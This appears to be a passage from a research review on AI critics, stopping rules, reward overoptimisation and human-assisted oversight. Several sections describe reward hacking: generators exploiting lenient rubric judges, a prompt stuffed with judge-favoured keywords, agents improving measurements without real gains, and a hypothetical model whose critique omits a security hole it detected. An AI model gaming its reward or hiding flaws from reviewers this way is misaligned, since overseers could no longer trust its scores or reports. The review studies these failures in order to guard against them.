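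In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a system that, for its hardest problems, keeps a pool of candidate proofs, has the model check each one 64 times, and uses the criticisms to revise the best ones. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts confirmed complete solutions to five of the six Olympiad problems and to 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Each of these solutions had passed all 64 checks.

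That rule requires a very low false rejection rate. If the checks were independent and each rejected 5% of correct proofs, only about 4% of correct proofs would pass all 64. For half to pass, the rate would have to be about 1%. Shao and colleagues trained their critic with a meta-verifier that penalised it for reporting faults that weren't there, which should lower the rate. The system can also lose some correct proofs and still succeed because it has many candidates, whereas a loop that revises a single answer has only one.

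### Rates that change between rounds

VRR-Stop also assumes that c and d stay the same in every round. Yang and colleagues make the same assumption in their theory of repeated self-correction, where accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to VRR-Stop's boundary. They use this number to predict the accuracy of a whole set of answers, whereas VRR-Stop compares it with the belief about each answer.

For a single question, the model's chances of fixing or breaking its answer do not depend on the round, because it sees only its latest answer when it tries again. The analysis then assumes that the average rates of fixing (c) and breaking (d) answers over all the questions are constant too. Under this assumption, accuracy approaches its ceiling faster when c + d is closer to 1, and the ceiling is 100% if an oracle prevents any correct answer from being broken.

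To test the theory, they measured c and d in one round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight datasets. The prompt only asked the question again, so these tests did not cover feedback from a separate critic.

The average rates can change between rounds even if the rates for each question don't. For example, if half of the wrong answers have a 60% chance of being fixed in each round and the other half are never fixed, the correction rate falls from 30% in the first round to 17% in the second and 8% in the third, because fewer of the remaining errors are fixable. This may also be why the generators' accuracy in Jiang and colleagues' experiments on feedback levelled off below 100%, even though an oracle kept them from revising correct answers.

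In Wu and colleagues' test on unaltered GSM8K problems, the correction rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth. If the damage rate was still about 0.02, the boundary had dropped from 0.95 to about 0.6. A loop that still used the first-round rates would revise many answers that it should leave alone. In the stress setting with the same model, success fell to 0.246 after one round, 0.122 after three and 0.116 after five. If the rates had stayed constant, it should have levelled off at 0.29.

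In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues made the rates change abruptly. They limited first drafts to 256 tokens, which cut many short, and success rose from 0.45 to 0.87 over two rounds as revisions completed the drafts. From the third round they altered the reviser's copy of the problem, and success fell to 0.12 by the sixth. Stopping after two rounds on every problem would have given 0.867, but VRR-Stop reached only 0.693, or 0.720 when given the true first-round rates.

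Wu and colleagues object that Yang and colleagues' theory cannot describe a rise followed by a fall. Wu and colleagues' own model of a loop that always revises has the same limitation when its rates are constant, unless c + d is greater than 1. To describe this pattern, both models would need rates that vary by round, and a developer would have to estimate those rates from labelled revisions collected in later rounds.

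### Looking more than one revision ahead

VRR-Stop can stop too soon because it compares stopping now with making exactly one more revision. In the worked example, one revision would lower the belief that the answer is correct from 0.80 to 0.78, so the rule stops. But if two revisions remain, the loop could revise once, collect four new verdicts and revise again only if two or fewer accept. Its chance of ending with a correct answer would then be 0.83. The first revision does slightly more harm than good on average, but the loop can check the result and revise again if it looks bad. The advantage is under 3 percentage points and assumes that the verdicts are independent, so it could easily be too small to justify the extra calls.

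A loop can sometimes decide when to stop by looking only one revision ahead. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) studies a loop that tries to make programs faster and use less memory. The loop scores each program by running it against tests and keeps the best version so far, so another revision can cost money but cannot lower the score. The expected improvement also shrinks as the score rises. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the best policy is to stop once the score reaches a threshold that is the same in every round. Because only one more revision is possible in the last round, comparing that revision's expected improvement with its cost gives the threshold for every round.

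The threshold depends on how much the developer values a better program. One more revision with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent, so if a perfect score is worth a dollar, the loop should continue only while the next revision is expected to raise the score by more than 0.01. On 50 programming tasks, this policy gave a better balance of score and cost than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. This held for all three models tested and every value assigned to a perfect score.

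Those results depend on tests that measure the program directly. Keeping the best version is much riskier when a weak critic chooses it. In Wu and colleagues' Llama test, keeping the answer with the most acceptances scored 45 points lower than VRR-Guard, which requires a margin of five.

A model can also learn to estimate the total value of all further revisions. In *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier that revises its prediction step by step. A value network, a critic in the older sense, estimates how much more the prediction is likely to improve, and the classifier stops when the estimate is zero or less. The estimate can be high for a confident but wrong prediction, and low for an ambiguous image that more steps would not clarify. They tested this only on images, so it is uncertain whether a language model could learn equally useful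 estimates.

### Letting the generator decide

SVR trains the generator to provide its own stopping signal, whereas the systems above need separate verdicts, tests or a value estimate. After each answer, the model gives a verdict and a confidence, and the loop stops if the verdict is "Correct" with a confidence of at least 0.85. The training reward includes the squared-difference penalty described earlier and an extra penalty for confidently approving a wrong answer.

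Across seven sets of mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 56.3% with about three rounds per problem. The same trained models reached at most 45.0% when they revised every answer for the same number of rounds. Much of the gain therefore came from stopping at different times on different problems. A majority vote over ten answers from a model trained without revision scored about the same (56.4%) but used about twice as many tokens.

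The stopping signal was still unreliable. The loop stopped early on 86.3% of the problems, and about a third of those stops (29.9% of all problems) left a wrong answer. Raising the threshold above 0.85 did not help, apparently because the model then revised some correct answers into wrong ones.

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) uses changes in an error score to decide when to stop. The system, built on GPT-4, bases the score on three signs of error: disagreement among five fresh solutions, low stated confidence and gaps between reasoning steps. It stops when the score changes by less than 0.05 between rounds. If the answer switches back to an earlier one, the system returns the version with the lowest score. If the score rises by more than 0.1, it restores the previous version.

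On 440 reasoning tasks built for the study with GPT-4, the full system was 79.8% accurate. Accuracy fell to 76.7% without the component that decides when to stop, and to 77.1% without the ability to restore earlier versions. But the main stopping rule depends only on whether the error score has changed, not on how high it is. If the model repeats the same mistake and gets a score of 0.64 both times, the loop treats the answer as settled.

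## What happens when a generator is optimised against its critic?

A critic's error rates describe the outputs on which they were measured. If a developer trains a generator to raise the critic's score, or picks the highest-scoring of many outputs, the resulting outputs will differ from those. They improve where the critic judges quality correctly, but they also contain more of whatever the critic overrates. Reward overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the critic's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

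*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding the same bias to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. Noise wastes part of the optimisation effort, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 3 points above average can be expected to be only 1.5 points better than average, and the other half of the apparent gain is luck.

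A bias that depends on the answer can do much more damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the critic's training data, the critic may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. A generator optimised against it will then keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

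### The point where quality peaks

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a generator can be optimised before this happens. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the "gold" score that the 6-billion-parameter model gave to GPT-3's answers.

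They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original one. In best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 0.8 for the best of 4 answers, 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The change in gold score, R, closely followed one formula for selection and another for reinforcement learning:

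- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly it wears off, with separate values for each method. In selection, quality peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

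Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter generator did not exploit the proxy more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common precaution, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

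These models are now old, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

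While K is well below log M, more optimisation can help. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and the generator risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The formula fitted the results closely (R² of 97% to 99%). It implies that gains grow slowly with more data, since increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about a quarter.

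### Selection and revision without training

Generating many answers and choosing the one that the critic scores highest can have the same effect without changing the generator. Suppose a critic is reliable except on the 5% of answers that it scores highest. The chance of choosing one of those unreliably scored answers is 5% with a single answer, 40% with 10 answers, and 92% with 50.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. It proves that, for best-of-n and some related methods, average true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so an imperfect critic doesn't always make it decline.

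The same problem affects the decision to stop. If a loop accepted only answers that this critic scored in the top 5%, every answer it returned would come from the unreliable region.

Khalaf and colleagues tested a softer rule that picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores. In one experiment, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the true quality of the top-scoring 5% to fall as the critic's score rose. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-tuned soft rule achieved about 10% higher true quality than always picking the top score. At the best setting, score and true quality are uncorrelated among the answers the rule selects, so favouring high scores more would not help. To find this setting, a developer needs a sample of answers with trustworthy quality scores. The experiments used small Pythia models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current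 ones.

Scores can also rise misleadingly when a generator repeatedly revises one answer. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays. The same model acted as both judge and author. Over five rounds, the judge scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote the essay. Three people with humanities backgrounds then rated each version using the same criteria, and nobody rated two versions from the same chain of revisions.

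With GPT-3.5 as the judge, its scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept improving. With GPT-4 as the judge, its scores were still inflated, but the human ratings rose in the later rounds.

When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The inflation therefore probably came from the conversation, perhaps because the judge raised its scores when an essay followed its advice. This result fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' suggestion that author and judge share misconceptions, which lead the essays towards flaws that neither detects.

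The gap between the judge and humans was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. With only 23 essays in each setting, the test could easily have missed a real gap. Still, it is an easy precaution to get the final verdict from a copy of the critic that has not seen the earlier rounds.

Prompts can also adapt to a critic. Wahi reports a case in which an automatic system rewrote the prompt of a model that looks for defects. The share of the model's explanations that passed a judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case. The new prompt told the model to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of keywords that the judge favoured. A prompt like this can do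 more damage than one bad revision of an essay because it affects every later answer. Prompts are easy to read, though, so a developer who looked at this one could have noticed the problem.

### Training against current critics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of its criteria that a critic marked as satisfied. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers but did not influence training.

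Before training, the weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, as judged by the panel's majority. The stronger critic, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the critic had newly credited. With the weak critic, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger critic, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

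Some of the rise may have occurred because the generator ran out of genuine improvements to make, leaving mostly borderline criteria that the weak critic credited in one check but not in another. But the generator trained with the weak critic also got worse on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations. It did best after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the generator trained with the stronger critic kept improving until the end.

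The generator exploited the same kinds of critic error throughout training. The critics mainly credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The weak critic made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. A developer could therefore find a critic's likely weak points by examining its mistakes before training starts.

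A second problem lay in the rubrics, and a more accurate critic did not solve it. After the medical model was trained on rewards from the stronger critic, the panel, using the rubrics, preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same kind of judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

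About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. A generator could therefore score higher by adding claims, even if some were false. HealthBench has a milder form of this imbalance, so the improvement on it with the stronger critic does not show whether the answers got better overall.

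Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal for when to stop training that requires no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the generator writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then measure how much less probability the generator assigns to those answers when the rubric is left out of its prompt. This gap shrinks as the generator learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training critic's score peaked at or near the end of training, even in runs where quality had already begun to fall. The signal tracks quality only as the rubric defines it, so it would not show whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

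A second judge can provide another warning. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family regrades the answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls, constant leniency in either judge cannot explain the opposite trends. But if both judges favour long answers, both scores may rise while quality falls.

The problem also persists when measurements from running code replace the critic. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, studied agents that repeatedly revised programs to improve a measured result. In 73.8% of attempts on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the agents improved the measurement without improving performance on the real task.

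### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trained its critic

DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao et al., November 2025) is the most fully documented case of a generator that trained against a critic and produced proofs that human experts accepted. The critic, called a verifier, lists a proof's faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

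To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its reply follows the required format. Like the reward in *ProCrit*, this one favours extreme scores over calibrated ones. A single full score can therefore hide considerable doubt, which is one reason to check each proof many times.

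This reward depends only on the score, so it has the same loophole as the first stage of Critique-RL. When a proof is flawed, the verifier can earn the full reward by giving the right low score and inventing a fault to justify it.

Shao and colleagues closed it with a meta-verifier. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults existed and justified the score, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict their grades. The verifier's reward then became

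R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the reply has the right form and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms are multiplied, a right score with a worthless analysis now earns nothing.

On proofs set aside for testing, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Part of the increase could be overoptimisation, because the verifier had been trained to get high grades from the meta-verifier. Expert grades of the same analyses would have been better evidence.

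### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The generator started from the trained verifier and earned the verifier's score for each proof. At first, when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. Shao and colleagues therefore added a reward for the self-assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z).

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high when the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and its analysis passes meta-verification. The table shows the highest reward available in several cases.

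| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator earns some reward for admitting failure, but much less than for a correct proof, so it has little reason to give up early. Its best strategy is to find and repair as many faults as it can before it answers. However, "honest" here means agreeing with the verifier, so if the verifier overlooks an error, the generator earns the full reward for overlooking it too.

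### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples of them. Expert labelling was slow, so the researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check every analysis that reported a fault. They counted an analysis as valid if most of these checks confirmed it.

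A proof was labelled with the lowest score it received if enough valid analyses gave it that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the label was 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures.

Extra analyses cannot catch an error that the verifier never recognises, just as repeated verdicts cannot in a revision loop. Here, a proof with such an error also enters the training data with a label of 1, which can train the next verifier to accept it.

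### The search and its results

For the hardest problems, the final generator writes and checks every proof itself. It starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In each round, it keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report faults, and writes a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs. If each new proof also gets 64 analyses, a round requires 32,768 analyses. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

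The table separates results that human experts graded from those that the system's own verifier graded.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% of points | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems and part of another, 73.8% of points | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 problems, 118 of 120 points | Experts |
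| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five fields | Own verifier |
| 31 Olympiad shortlist problems | Scores rose as the system made more revisions | Own verifier |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The expert grades are strong evidence that the system can write correct proofs. The comparison on in-house problems is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with the verifier that graded it and the other two models had not. Some of the rise in the shortlist result could also reflect proofs that scored better with the verifier without being more correct.

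The contests also provide only limited evidence about the stopping rule. All 20 fully solved problems had proofs that passed the 64 checks. Even if no flawed proof passed, the true share of accepted proofs that are correct could be as low as about 86% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). On the four problems without a full solution, Shao and colleagues say the generator typically recognised the real faults in its proofs, but four cases are too few to show how often the system would wrongly stop on a problem it cannot solve.

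The paper also doesn't show which part of the method prevented serious overoptimisation. The meta-verifier, the updated training data and the large number of checks could each have helped. Comparing expert grades with the verifier's scores at several points in training would have shown whether the two ever diverged.

### Retraining the critic as the generator changes

Gao and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of how much a developer gains by updating the critic. Suppose the generator covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new critic trained on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

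k × (d / k) × (α − β log(d / k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k, which grows by the same amount each time the number of rounds doubles. The αd term does not change. Gao and colleagues interpret β as mostly reflecting the critic's failures on outputs unlike its training data, which new examples can fix. In their view, noise in the critic's scores lowers α, so it remains a problem in every round. They expected the formula to break down when the steps became too small.

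In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of retraining with small Pythia models, again using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation shrank with each round but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new critic on all the data collected so far worked much better than training it on only the latest data.

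When each round continued from the previous generator, quality often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with an updated critic. Starting each round from the original model was safer, but gave up some of the progress that further optimisation might have made.

A critic's advice can also go out of date when its score is not used as the reward. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on shopping, household, science and search tasks and rewarded them using each task's own scoring system. Their method, ECHO, trains the critic at the same time as the agent and rewards the critic when its feedback improves the agent's next attempt.

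Improvements near a perfect score earn the critic more. If s is the score before the revision and s′ the score after it, the critic's reward is

ln[(1.1 − s) / (1.1 − s′)].

Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. This encourages the critic to look for the small faults that remain in good attempts. Replacing this reward with the plain difference in scores lowered the agent's final results on both tasks used for the comparison.

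The table shows results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training method | Shopping (WebShop) | Household (ALFWorld) | Science (SciWorld) | Search (DeepSearch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Critic trained alongside the agent | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

On two of the tasks, agents did worse with a frozen critic than with no critic. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, this happened only on the science task. The agents' typical mistakes changed during training, which supports Li and colleagues' explanation that the frozen critic's advice became stale. But the frozen critic was apparently the untrained starting model, so it may also have done poorly because it never learned to give good advice. A fairer test would train a critic for a while, freeze it and then continue training the agent. On the shopping task, the agent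 with the frozen critic did well at first and fell behind later, as we would expect if the advice became stale.

The gain from updating the critic was smaller on writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Training Qwen3-8B with a fixed critic raised its WritingBench score from 72.33 to 75.96. Updating the critic and generator in turn over three rounds, with the same total number of training examples, raised it to 76.72. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, annotators preferred the version trained with the updated critic on 36 and the version trained with the fixed critic on 5. But the generator also trained on its own newer answers in each round, so the updated critic may not account for all of the improvement.

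Retraining the critic works best when its training data lacked the generator's new kinds of output and someone can label them correctly. It cannot correct a mistake in the source of the labels. A new critic trained on Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics would still reward long answers with more false claims, and ECHO's critic and agent would both follow a flawed task score. Gao and colleagues similarly note that people may choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

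A small set of new labels can also give false confidence. The developers in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* adjusted their judge's prompt on 15 cases until 80% of its verdicts matched human labels. On the full set of 54 software repositories, only 51.9% matched. Developers should therefore test each updated critic on the current generator's outputs, using trustworthy labels that played no part in the update.

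## Do critics help people check work they could not check alone?

Retraining a critic works only if someone can label the generator's new errors correctly, and people find this harder as generators improve. A critic might help by pointing out errors that people would otherwise miss. Experiments since 2022 show that people find more flaws with a critic's help. It is less clear whether they also judge the work better, because they often accept a critic's false claims. Generators similarly replace correct answers after false critiques.

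### Finding more flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the narrator describes a king who turns out to be a character in the video game *Minecraft*. The model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected the setting to a video game.

The researchers trained one model to write, critique and revise summaries, and to judge whether a summary had flaws and whether a critique was helpful. Because the critic and the generator were the same model, the critic should have been able to recognise any mistake that the generator could.

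Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labellers working alone, and rated these summaries lower (4.9 instead of 5.6 out of 7).

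Labellers could have reported more flaws just by accepting false critiques. The misleading summaries made it possible to check this, because their writers knew which flaw they had hidden. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers also judged whether the other reported flaws were real. Overall, they considered 73% of the unassisted reports and 71% of the assisted ones valid, so labellers were about as careful with help as without it. But since they reported more flaws with help, the number of false reports rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

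These labellers could have checked the summaries alone. The task took ten minutes at most, and the instructions were to read only as much of the passage as they needed. The experiment shows that a critic can make a quick check more thorough, which is easier than helping people judge work they could not check alone.

Finding more flaws also does not guarantee better decisions. In an earlier trial, Saunders and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two summaries and compared their choices with the combined judgment of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved the choices significantly, while the model's critiques improved them only slightly, which could have been due to chance.

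### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A model can be better at detecting flaws than at explaining them. To measure the difference, Saunders and colleagues used two methods to choose between two summaries the model had written for the same question. The first used the model's score for how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The second had a person judge whether each of the model's critiques was valid and how serious the problem was, then picked the summary with the less serious problem. If the scores lead to better choices, the model is detecting something that its critiques leave out.

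The scores led to better choices of summaries than the critiques did, and the gap stayed about the same as the models got larger. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also detected flaws better. The scores also worked better on a type of logic puzzle, while the critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. The researchers suspect that the critiques had an unfair advantage on those two tasks, because an exact checker had already removed false critiques.

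The model's flaw scores were also more accurate than its critiques at distinguishing honest summaries from misleading ones, even when the model could choose the most promising of many critiques.

This gap is a problem for oversight because people can check an explanation but not a bare score. Suppose a model writes a program with a security hole. It gives the program a high flaw score, but its critique mentions only a badly named variable. A reviewer who relies on the critique approves the program. If approvals are the reward in training, the model learns to write more programs like this one, and the flaws left in its programs will increasingly be ones that the critiques don't mention.

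The reviewer could reject the program because of the score, but would then be trusting a judgment without knowing the reason for it, and the reason might have nothing to do with a flaw. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to be poor.

Scores learned from human labels also tend to miss whatever the labellers missed. Critiques can sometimes avoid this limit. If no labeller knows about a certain kind of security hole, a model cannot learn from their labels to give programs with that hole a high flaw score. A critique could still describe the hole, and a person who had never thought of it could confirm it was there.

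### Training a critic on inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested critics on harder and more realistic work with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model they trained to review code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors tried each bug on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that the critic missed at least once in three attempts.

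They then compared several critiques of the altered program, rating each on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it invented bugs or raised trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to earn high scores from it.

The inserted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. When they compared critiques of unaltered programs, they disagreed more often about which critique was better. Critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse, even at finding bugs that nobody had inserted.

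Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on programs with natural errors and over 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs. People had already caught all of the natural errors, so those were probably easier for people to find. The contractors who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Some did not know the software libraries involved, and McAleese and colleagues expect that some specialists would have beaten the model.

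They also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When second contractors rerated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

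The difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques helped people see flaws. The 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged, which were presumably worse than average. The contractors had also just read an argument that the answer was flawed, and some may have agreed because the argument was persuasive. A fairer test would have shown the flagged answers to other contractors without the critiques, and included some answers with critiques known to be false.

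### The critic, the person and the two together

CriticGPT caught more bugs when it made more claims, but it also invented more. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues had the model write 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which miss fewer problems but contain more false or trivial complaints. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for people labelling training data.

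Contractors working alone missed the most problems but reported the fewest nonexistent ones. CriticGPT alone was much more thorough but reported many more nonexistent problems. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, and the number of nonexistent problems fell between the other two. At the same level of thoroughness, the edited critiques contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's own critiques did at any setting.

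The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so they helped mainly by removing bad comments. This works well if the critic finds nearly every bug and people can recognise its false claims. But it offers little protection against bugs the critic misses, because people then have no comment to check.

McAleese and colleagues wanted better critiques to lead to better-trained models, but they did not test whether this happens. They point out that critics might introduce consistent biases into the labels, which could do more harm in training than people's scattered mistakes.

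### Looking only where the critic points

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* that a critic can also narrow a person's search. In an experiment with 29 professional developers, they planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch and others starting from a review by GPT-4. For a third group of programs, they received a list of every planted problem, which they believed was an automatic review.

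| Starting point | Average problems reported | Median share of planted problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% |
| List of all planted problems | 9.6 | 100% |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews mostly commented on the lines that GPT-4 had pointed out, and they kept 89% of its comments on average. The extra problems they reported were mostly minor. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers working alone. If they had searched as well as they did alone and added what they found to GPT-4's list, they would have reported well over 50% of the planted problems, unless they and GPT-4 found almost exactly the same ones.

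Neither kind of automatic review saved time or made the developers more confident. Even with the complete list, they had to read the code to check each comment. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after a person has finished their own review, which would keep the two searches separate.

The experiment had only 24 reviews per group, so it could have missed a real benefit. Its results are consistent with GPT-4's help either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current AI reviewers. Even so, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of code review agents, cites the experiment as a warning against trusting model-written reviews too much.

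A critique can also pull several people's judgments closer together. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small study in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is too small a sample to establish this effect. Still, close agreement among people who have read the same critique is weaker evidence that their judgment is right than agreement among people who worked separately.

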